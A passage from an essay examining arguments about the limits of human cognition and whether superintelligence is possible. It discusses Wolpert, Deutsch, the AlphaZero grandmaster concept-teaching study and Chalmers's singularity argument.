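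His stronger evidence gives good reasons to think that evolution left human intelligence far below the maximum. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should favour brains that use only as much as they need for survival and reproduction. People can also hold only about seven separate items in working memory, while a cheap computer can hold millions.

Wolpert's statistical argument is weaker. As far as we know, no other species has ever been able to understand reality fully. Wolpert applies reasoning like Laplace's rule of succession, by which a billion species without that ability would give us about a one in a billion chance of having it. But the same calculation would give people a one in a billion chance of being able to do calculus, which we can do and no other species can. The rule assumes that the next case is much like the earlier ones, and people clearly differ from other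 species in mathematical ability.

Wolpert also describes an endless ladder of more powerful reasoners, with some above us wherever we stand on it. Turing proved that no ordinary computer can determine which programs ever finish, but we can imagine giving one an "oracle", a device that always answers this question correctly. This computer would face new questions that it couldn't answer, a second oracle would answer those, and so on for ever.

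The mathematics is correct, but nobody knows of a physical process that could serve as an oracle, so the ladder doesn't show that such minds could exist. A superintelligence wouldn't need an oracle. The programs that beat people at chess and protein folding run on ordinary computers, and they won by using ordinary computation better.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch rejects cognitive closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind could explain. Part of his case rests on Turing's result that a single machine can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same steps. Deutsch infers that if thinking is a kind of computation, another mind could have more speed and memory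 than ours but couldn't have thoughts that are closed to us. We can also build machines to add to our own speed and memory.

Steps that a person could follow in principle may take far too long in practice. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone doing one operation a second by hand, without sleeping, would take about 32 million years to repeat one second of its work. Following the steps also wouldn't amount to understanding them. One of Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds could check a proof of Gödel's theorem symbol by symbol without understanding what it meant.

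A mind that is a universal computer could run any program, but it might never come up with the one it needs. Suppose the explanation of some phenomenon is a program only 100 bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, programs of that length, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. People surely don't search like this. As Deutsch would say, they make creative guesses and then criticise them. But he also says that nobody yet knows how creativity works, so nobody has shown that human guesses can reach every explanation.

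Deutsch's view would not rule out superintelligence even if it were correct. A universal explainer that thought a million times as fast as any person and forgot nothing could outperform us in nearly every field, even if we could eventually follow all its thoughts. If Deutsch is wrong, some minds may be able to think things that we can't, so a superintelligence could surpass us even further.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

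Researchers can test whether people can learn a machine's concepts by trying to teach them those concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues did this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess without seeing any human games. A journal version of the paper, *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

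AlphaZero doesn't describe its concepts in words, so the researchers had to extract them from its network, which represents each chess position as a long list of numbers. When AlphaZero searches ahead, it rates some continuations above others. The researchers looked for patterns in the numbers that consistently separated the higher-rated continuations from the lower-rated ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

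The researchers then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it began to choose the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They compared the remaining concepts with human games to keep those that seemed new to people.

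Four grandmasters took part in the study, which had three phases. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied such positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The table shows the 2023 preprint's figures for how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Gain in points |
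|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| Second | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| Third | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, and the average rose from 24 to about 46 per cent, but they were tested on few positions. The percentages fit tests of 12 positions for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's gain a single position. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play rather than from learning a specific concept.

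Even so, this is decent evidence that a machine can have useful concepts that the best human players lack, and that those players can learn some of them fairly quickly. Grandmasters had spent their lives on chess without acquiring these ideas, so people may be able to form a concept even if they have long missed it. The results don't show how well the players understood the ideas. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, a player might reliably find the right move and still feel that it makes no sense.

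The experiment can't show whether some of AlphaZero's concepts are unlearnable, because the researchers had already removed the ones that were hard to teach. Only about 24 of every 1,000 possible concepts passed that test. The other 976 weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, since the test measured whether a neural network could learn them, some of the patterns may not have been real concepts, and a different way of teaching might have worked. Schut and colleagues also report a case in which a grandmaster didn't learn the concept, but a better lesson might have succeeded. It would be useful to teach grandmasters some of the rejected concepts, mixed in with the others. If players learned both kinds equally well, the network's results would be a poor guide to what people can learn.

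### Conceiving of a superintelligence

Conceiving that a superintelligence could exist is different from understanding its thoughts. In 2002 the philosopher David Chalmers named a weaker and a stronger sense of "conceivable". A claim is *negatively* conceivable if reasoning can't rule it out, and *positively* conceivable if we can imagine it in detail. Chalmers also separates what seems conceivable at first from what would still seem so after ideal reflection. For example, someone who hasn't seen Euclid's proof may find nothing wrong with the idea of a largest prime number, though the idea contains a contradiction.

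As far as anyone has shown, a superintelligence is negatively conceivable, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction. Machines already play chess and Go far better than people, and nothing that actually happens can be contradictory, so any contradiction would have to arise when one system does this well in nearly every field. It is hard to see how it would, because if separate programs could beat people in each field, a single system could pass every task to the right program.

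We can also positively conceive of some kinds of superintelligence. One example is a group of a few thousand of the best scientists, engineers and doctors who together do a thousand years of thinking in a day. Each of their thoughts is an ordinary human thought, so we can imagine the group in about as much detail as any research institute. We can't do this for a mind with concepts that no person can form, because we can't say what those concepts are, only that the mind has them.

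People's failure to imagine such a mind in detail is poor evidence that it is impossible. Chalmers argued that ideal conceivability is a guide to what is possible, but the doubter's argument relies on the reverse claim, that whatever people can't imagine in detail can't exist. Nagel's nine-year-olds can't imagine general relativity in any detail, but they would be wrong to conclude that nobody could have thought of it.

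#### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

By his own account, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge proposed a story early in his career about a person with superhuman intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In 1993 Vinge made this limit central to his idea of a technological singularity, a point beyond which people can't foresee events because minds greater than ours are shaping them.

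Yudkowsky later pointed out that a weaker chess player can still confidently predict the result of a champion's game, even without being able to predict every move. Anyone who could predict every move could play as well as the champion by making those moves. Someone who picks moves at random is also unpredictable, but we would expect that person to lose. To tell these two players apart, we need to know what the champion is trying to achieve and have some evidence of skill, but we don't need to know what the champion is thinking.

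Programs like Stockfish have played enough games to earn a rating, whereas a general superintelligence would begin without a record in most fields. We also can't expect any amount of intelligence to win where winning is impossible, as in noughts and crosses against a careful opponent. So although we can easily conceive of a mind that outperforms us, it is much harder to say which particular things it would achieve.

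#### Chalmers's argument for a singularity

Chalmers thought superintelligence was more than conceivable. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he turned Good's intelligence explosion into an argument with explicit premises. He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

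1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades of it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades of that.
4. So there will be AI++, within centuries.

Each step includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the next system, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

Chalmers supported the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because nobody can have much cleverer children just by getting better at it. Writing a better learning program might be extendible. The third premise also requires each increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

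If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10 per cent more capable, fifty generations multiply the starting ability by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, ability never exceeds about 1.21 times the starting point, however many generations follow. Chalmers listed such diminishing returns among the structural obstacles to his argument. Nobody has measured which pattern real machines would follow, and Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis concentrates on growth assumptions of this kind. Designing a successor may also require long experiments, which would slow the process even if the gains did not shrink.

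Chalmers considered other obstacles too. A machine could get better at designing machines without getting better at medicine or politics. People or machines might also choose not to keep designing better machines, a possibility he took more seriously than most of the other obstacles.

He also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit close to the human level. He accepted that the laws of physics may set a limit somewhere, but saw no reason to think that evolution had stopped just short of it. Hutter faced the same question when he asked where people fall on a scale with a maximum, and the work of the philosophers of closure is also relevant.

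### What follows if the human mind is narrow

Chomsky, Fodor, McGinn, Nagel and Wolpert all give reasons to think that some of what there is to know is beyond human minds. Their reasons mostly concern specifically human traits, such as our ancestry and the energy our brains can use. If those traits are what limit us, a mind without them might understand more. Chomsky has said that creatures with a different make-up might find some of our mysteries easy, and Wolpert expects future organisms to have abilities that no living species has.

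Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible because human minds are limited must also argue that the limit applies to every possible mind, or at least to every mind people could build, and that it takes effect near the human level.

The best argument that humans can't build a superintelligence is probably that we can build only machines that think in our concepts. AlphaZero is some evidence against that, since it learned no concepts from human games and arrived at ideas that grandmasters didn't have. A doubter can reply that these ideas were implicit in the rules of chess, which people invented, but the grandmasters knew the same rules and still didn't have the ideas. Even a machine limited to our concepts could discover a lot with them, just as mathematicians have spent a century proving new theorems from much the same axioms.

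We might sometimes recognise a mind far above ours by its results, even if we couldn't follow its reasoning. A doubter who says that we couldn't recognise such a mind, and that it is therefore meaningless to talk about one, overlooks this. Nagel's nine-year-olds couldn't follow an adult engineer's calculations, but they could see that her bridges stayed up while theirs fell down. It would be harder for them to judge a plan that would take a hundred years to show results, or an answer that none of them could check. Such cases make it hard to decide whether to trust a superior mind, but they aren't reasons to think that it couldn't exist.

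Some limits, such as the one Turing proved, apply equally to every computer, but a supercomputer still forecasts the weather better than a cheap laptop.
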